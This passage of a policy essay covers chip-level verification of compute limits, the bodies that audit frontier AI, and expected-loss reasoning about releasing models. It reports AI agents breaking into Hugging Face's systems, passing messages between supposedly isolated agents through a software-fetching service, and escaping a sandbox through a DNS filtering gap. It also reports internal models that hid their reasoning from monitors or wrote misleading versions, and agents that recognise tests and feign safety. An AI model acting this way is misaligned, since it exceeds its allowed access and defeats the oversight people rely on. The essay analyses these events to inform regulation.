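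Inspectors could instead look for many alarms at once. At the lower rate, about 32 of the 100,000 chips would raise a false alarm in any ten seconds. A hidden training run on 1,000 chips would add hundreds of alarms almost immediately after it started. If inspectors set a threshold of 100 alarms in ten seconds, false alarms would almost never reach it by chance, provided they were independent. But a software update could set off alarms on thousands of chips together, and a hidden run on 50 chips would stay below the threshold.

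A second, automatic check could deal with the remaining alarms. Suppose that after each alarm a computer re-runs some of that chip's declared work for one minute. Checking 11,000 alarms an hour would keep about 190 chips busy, or 0.2% of the data centre. If this cleared 99.9% of the false alarms, about 11 an hour would be left for people to examine. That is still more than 250 a day, so they would probably need a third check before anyone visited the building. Each extra check can also clear a real violation by mistake. If the second check detects only 90% of real violations, the whole system can't catch more than 90%.

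### What the checks leave open

These methods apply only to chips that inspectors know about, so a company with hidden chips could pass every check and do its forbidden work elsewhere. The methods also differ in how much they reveal about known chips. An alarm from Kimpson's detector means only that the chip did something unlike its declared work. The alarm goes off for a climate model as readily as for AI training, and it also goes off for a training run that discards all its results.

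Re-running can establish much more, including which model ran and its inputs and outputs. But somebody still has to decide whether an answer about chemistry helps a student or a poisoner. Cankaya suggests that AI systems in the sealed room could make some of these judgements. They would need to raise few false alarms and resist text written to mislead them.

These checks don't show whether a newly trained model is dangerous. Suppose two companies each declare a training run of 10^25 FLOP, which is within the limit, and inspectors confirm every step of both. One model may still be good at finding flaws in hospital software while the other is not, and inspectors would have to test both models to find out. The hashes would help only by letting inspectors confirm that the model they test is the one the company trained and later runs.

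## Who does the checking, and how to decide when evidence is inconclusive

Testing both companies' models would take skilled people, access to the models, and the authority to act on the results. No existing body has enough of all three. The main candidates are the UK's AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the European Union's AI Office, and private evaluators such as METR.

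| Body | People and money | Can it demand access to a model? | Whom it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Over 100 technical staff, and an extra £120 million from October 2026 | No | A government department and the companies' goodwill |
| CAISI | Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | No, it works through agreements with companies | The US Department of Commerce and the companies' goodwill |
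| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff, many of them working on policy and research funding | Yes | The European Commission |
| Private evaluators | Usually small teams, living on donations or fees | Only as far as a company agrees | The companies' goodwill, and sometimes their money |

The AI Security Institute tests leading models before their public release. The UK has pledged it an extra £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or about $161 million every day and a half.

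AISI also has to keep the companies willing to cooperate. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) describes it as having to act cautiously while calls for regulation grow louder. If AISI could fine developers, they might send lawyers to meetings instead of engineers. But without legal powers, AISI can do little about a company that declines to take part.

The EU AI Office is the only one of the four with such powers. Since August 2026 its parent body, the European Commission, has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for the source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's main difficulty will be finding enough people with the expertise to know what to request.

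Private evaluators often have the expertise, and some now work inside the companies. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as on-site assessors. The arrangement's rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication help, but an evaluator that needs a company's permission to work still has a reason to avoid annoying that company. A regulator could weaken that incentive by choosing the evaluator and charging the company for the assessment.

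### What the rules let anyone verify

Large developers are expected to manage serious risks under the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and a voluntary American accord, but the three differ in how much an outsider can find out.

| Rule | What outsiders can check | What rests mainly on the company's word |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission can read documents and test models on the European market | How much compute a training run used, until somebody investigates |
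| SB 53 | Anyone can compare a company's published plans with its visible conduct | The test results, and the internal risk summaries it sends to the state |
| US accord | An external auditor can assess a company's controls | Whether the company fixes what the auditor finds |

SB 53 does not require an outside audit, but a developer must disclose how much outside evaluators took part in its assessments. A false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk can cost a large developer up to $1 million. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Both deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that never searches its records has no incidents to report.

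President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the other three layers.

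This is a sensible structure, and an honest company could learn a lot from it. But the auditor's findings go to the company's own board, and the accord creates no new legal requirements, so a company could legally dismiss an inconvenient auditor, though doing so would break its promise. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The Straits Times reports in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) that he is also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he did not specify who would sit on it.

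### Audits take longer than models last

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report came out on October 20 and covered models from July. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 twenty days later. If a careful audit takes three months and a company replaces its best model every four, the public will have an audit of the newest model for only one month in four. If the company instead replaces its best model every two months, each audit will describe a model that the company has already replaced.

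Legal deadlines have the same problem. Under EU rules, OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must revise a report sooner if further training changes what the model can do or a new use raises the risk. At the trend rate on Epoch AI's index, the best models gain about seven points in six months, a third of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

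Auditors can partly get around this by checking things that change more slowly than models. A company that keeps its training computers off the internet probably does so for several successive models, so an auditor who tests that isolation learns something about all of them. On-site assessors also save the weeks that outsiders spend negotiating access and learning how a company's systems work, though neither approach makes the tests faster.

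### Models that stay inside the company

Most checks happen just before a company releases a model, but companies also use models they haven't released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources described unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones and that were hard or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

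Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies did that, checks before release would cover a shrinking share of the most capable models. The checks might even encourage companies to keep models internal, because doing so would let them avoid an audit.

Keeping a model internal does not prevent it from harming outsiders. In July 2026, during an internal hacking test, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the model mainly responsible was a research model, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI had no plans to release. An inspector who checked models only before release would therefore not have examined it. The models wrote files to a service OpenAI used for fetching software components. They used it to pass messages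 between AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, and reached the internet through it.

The laws only partly cover such models. The AI Act applies mainly to models placed on the European market. SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to regularly send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company follows both laws, applies its risk assessments to released models. It also covers internal models in some cases, for risks from a model getting around human oversight.

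A better rule would attach checks to earlier events, such as the start of a large training run or the first time employees use a model in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, already recognises the importance of the second event by dividing a model's life into research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. It works in isolation during the research stage, but during internal use it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. A law could require an outside evaluator at the safety review.

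The evaluator would also need to know that the model exists. A company's list of its own models can't solve this completeness problem, but an evaluator could compare the list with records of how the company's chips have been used, and ask employees which models they use. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training. If other companies agree, they should have little objection in principle to a check that also starts in training.

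### Designs for an international inspectorate

National bodies can't inspect companies in countries that refuse to admit them. An international agreement would need inspectors whom rival governments accept. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses an Uppsala University database of 33 arms control agreements to work out what an international inspection body might look like.

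When two countries make an agreement, they nearly always inspect each other. American inspectors, for example, lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. Agreements among many countries use inspectors from an institution about ten times as often as agreements between two. With a hundred members, mutual inspection would require thousands of separate arrangements, and a country could dismiss any unwelcome finding as the work of an enemy. Institutions also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as countries that inspect each other.

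The Uppsala proposal of June 2026 therefore starts with a worldwide monitoring network. It would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and patterns of cloud computing, as well as voluntary readings from companies. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest facilities, and would visit other sites when the network detected an anomaly or a member asked them to.

The most original part of the design by Andersson Sundén and colleagues is a challenge inspection that an unusual pattern of computing would trigger automatically, so no government would have to make the accusation. No state has ever demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that governments hold back when the suspect has a powerful protector.

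This removes a real obstacle but creates a new argument about how sensitive the trigger should be. Suppose the network checks 2,000 data centres every week with a 1% false alarm rate. It would trigger more than 1,000 mistaken inspections a year, about four times as many as the OPCW's industrial inspections before the pandemic. A 0.1% rate would cut that to about 100, but the stricter trigger would miss more violations. Governments would argue about where to set the limit instead of whom to accuse, and each would know roughly which setting suited its own data centres.

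An automatic trigger also can't make a country admit the inspectors. Iran has kept IAEA inspectors out of its bombed sites since June 2025, despite a binding agreement with the agency. The United States would have similar reasons to refuse foreign inspectors access to chips its armed forces use. In September 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on the dangers of AI. Trump then said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The agreement is a useful start, but sharing warnings requires much less trust than giving inspectors access.

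Expertise may be almost as hard to obtain as access. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying two hundred inspectors $1 million each would cost $200 million a year. Rich countries could afford this, but a treaty body might struggle to justify paying its AI inspectors about ten times as much as nuclear inspectors. Borrowing engineers from the companies would be cheaper, but some of them would be inspecting their former or future employers.

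AI inspectors would also have to decide whether a particular ability is dangerous, a kind of judgement chemical inspectors can usually avoid. Sarin has no civilian use, so a chemical inspector who finds it has found a violation. A cluster of AI chips, however, can train medical models or cyberweapons.

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published in the law and policy journal Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. Such rules would spare inspectors some difficult judgements. For example, OpenAI has built a control system that should stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An inspector could give the order without warning and time the result. The test would show whether the company can stop the model, though not whether the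 model is dangerous.

### What a clean test result should change

Even a well-staffed inspectorate with full access would often have to act on inconclusive evidence. Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous, and inspectors have a test that detects 70% of dangerous models but also flags 5% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 new models, the test would flag 70 of the 100 dangerous ones and 45 of the 900 safe ones.

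That leaves 885 models with a clean result, and 30 of them are dangerous. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 3.4% (30 / 885). An alarm raises it to about 61% (70 / 115).

These results depend heavily on the starting figure, which nobody knows for real models.

| Chance of danger before the test | After a clean result | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 12% |
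| 10% | 3.4% | 61% |
| 30% | 12% | 86% |

A clean result divides the odds of danger by about 3.2 whatever the starting estimate, so people who strongly disagreed before the test will probably still disagree afterwards. The detection probability is also uncertain. It might be only 30% if models often recognise the test and behave well, and a clean result would then leave a 7.6% chance of danger instead of 3.4%.

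Whether 3.4% is low enough depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose delaying a release costs $100 million in lost sales and benefits to users, and gives the company enough time to find and fix any danger. Releasing the model then makes sense if the chance of danger, multiplied by the cost of the harm, is less than $100 million.

If a dangerous model would do $1 billion of harm, the expected loss from releasing the model after a clean result is $34 million, so the company should release it. After an alarm, the expected loss is $609 million, so the company should wait. If the harm would be $10 billion, the expected loss is $339 million even after a clean result, so the company should wait whatever the test result.

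With these figures, the test affects the decision only if the harm would be between about $160 million and $2.95 billion. Below that range the company should release the model even after an alarm, and above it the company should wait even after a clean result. A regulator worried about a very large harm would need a much better test before a clean result could justify a release.

More testing can be better than either releasing the model or delaying it immediately. Suppose the harm would be $5 billion. After one clean result, releasing the model has an expected loss of $170 million, while delaying it costs $100 million. A second test of the same quality, costing $10 million, would reduce the total expected cost to about $68 million if the company released the model after another clean result and delayed it after an alarm. The $68 million figure holds only if the two tests make independent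 mistakes.

The company and the public may also face different costs. Suppose the harm would be $10 billion, of which the company would pay only 5% and the public the rest. After a clean result, the company's expected loss is $17 million, so it would save money by releasing the model immediately. The public's expected loss would be more than $300 million. This is a good reason to have somebody outside the company decide whether to release the model, even if the company's experts are better at running the test.

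Expected losses in dollars are a poor guide when the harm could kill many people or be impossible to undo. A company can end a delay next month but can't recall a model after publishing its weights. Waiting can also do irreversible harm if it postpones a medicine that patients need now. Calculating expected losses can't settle such questions, but it does require people to state which losses they are counting.

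### Requiring a safety case first

A company that can't prove its model is safe could have to argue convincingly that it is before deploying it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation, nuclear power and other industries already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage AI companies to write and share them, and that governments consider using them to judge compliance with future regulation.

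A safety case changes who has to act when the evidence is weak. Under an ordinary testing rule, the company proceeds unless inspectors find a danger. If a safety case is required, the company has to wait until it can explain why the remaining 3.4% in the example is acceptable or how it will reduce that figure.

OpenAI's experience in autumn 2026 is the best available test of the idea. On September 20, an AI agent was doing a training task that involved searching a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into addresses, and used that gap to send questions to a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI's safety case had relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would catch any attempt that got through.

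The first assumption was wrong, while the second held up fairly well. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and that a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused all training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models, and lifted the pause on October 1 after adding blocks in two independent layers.

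OpenAI's safety case was wrong, but it stated the assumption, so the company could tell immediately that its argument no longer held. Without that statement, staff might have repaired the gap and continued. The pause was OpenAI's second in about three months. In August the company announced a two-week pause after finding that its Astra model presented a Critical hacking risk. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI's policy had committed it to pausing at that level.

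The more serious weakness is that OpenAI judged its own safety case. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI revised its safety policies during 2026, but a company that judges its own safety case will be tempted to accept a weak one when a rival is about to release a better model.

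There is also no agreed standard for a good safety case. While the September pause was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

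OpenAI later proposed that developers follow the same rules, since a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. Under the proposal, described in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each new threshold of capability, beginning with how well people can monitor a model. The proposal leaves open where the first threshold should be and how a developer would pass the check, so until somebody settles both, competitors could all sign up and still do quite different things.

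### Barring systems that nobody can safely test

*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), by Michael Cohen and colleagues, is about AI agents trained to pursue goals over long periods. A capable enough agent could recognise a safety test and behave well until it has a real opportunity to escape human control. Giving it a real opportunity would make the test itself dangerous. If testers gave it a fake one, the agent might notice, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence that it is safe.

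Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should tightly control the resources needed to build them. In the example, this means that the detection probability is close to zero for the most dangerous systems and that the harm could be enormous. A clean result would then hardly change the chance of danger, and no plausible loss from delay would justify going ahead.

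The argument has become stronger since 2024, because models now often recognise tests. The main practical difficulty is deciding which systems to ban. A regulator can't safely test whether an agent is capable enough to deceive the testers, for the reason Cohen and colleagues give, so the law would need a proxy such as compute. But the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. A strict limit would ban many useful systems that do long tasks in software and research, while a loose one might miss the first dangerous agent. A country that imposed the ban alone would also depend on other countries not building the same systems, and inspectors would have to check that they weren't.

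### Proceeding and monitoring

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that Anthropic backed this with a 186-page risk report and considered a pause unnecessary as long as its measures held. Neither company had stopped developing models altogether.

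Monitoring can greatly reduce the harm from a dangerous model that has passed its tests. If it stops four out of five such models before they do damage, the expected loss in the $5 billion example falls from $170 million to $34 million, and proceeding becomes better than waiting. According to the title of The Next Web's article, OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring uses about 20% of compute. That is expensive, but probably still cheaper than stopping.

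The four-in-five figure is probably too generous, because the models that remain after testing are the ones the test missed, and whatever helped them pass could also help them avoid the monitor. Developers have often watched for trouble by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but Mills's sources described advanced internal models that sometimes hide their reasoning completely or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

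Monitoring also has to be fast enough to limit the damage. OpenAI noticed the September agent quickly, and the agent had only asked a chatbot some questions, but a more harmful agent could have copied a lot of data in two and a half hours. Monitoring is a reasonable basis for proceeding when damage would build up slowly and the company can stop the model in seconds, but it protects much less against an action that takes one minute and can't be undone.

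### Building resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan recommend preparing society to withstand AI's effects, whatever the models can do. They expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

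Hospitals that keep offline copies of their records are safer whether an attacker uses a public model, a stolen one or no AI at all. In the example, halving the harm from $5 billion to $2.5 billion would lower the expected loss after a clean result to $85 million, which is less than the cost of delay. This would not require improving the test or agreeing on the 10%. Governments can also do this work without foreign inspectors. Britain's budget package in October 2026 included £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, nearly as much as the extra money for AISI.

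Organisations' slow adoption of AI is less reassuring about attacks than about ordinary business use. A hospital may take two years to approve a new computer system, but a criminal can start using a new model the day it becomes available. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face did not depend on any institution adopting them first. Resilience can also take years to build, and it works poorly against irreversible harms, such as a pandemic that kills millions before anyone makes a vaccine. A government can start building resilience today without knowing which forecast is right, but until that work is finished it would still need some way to decide whether the next model should go ahead.
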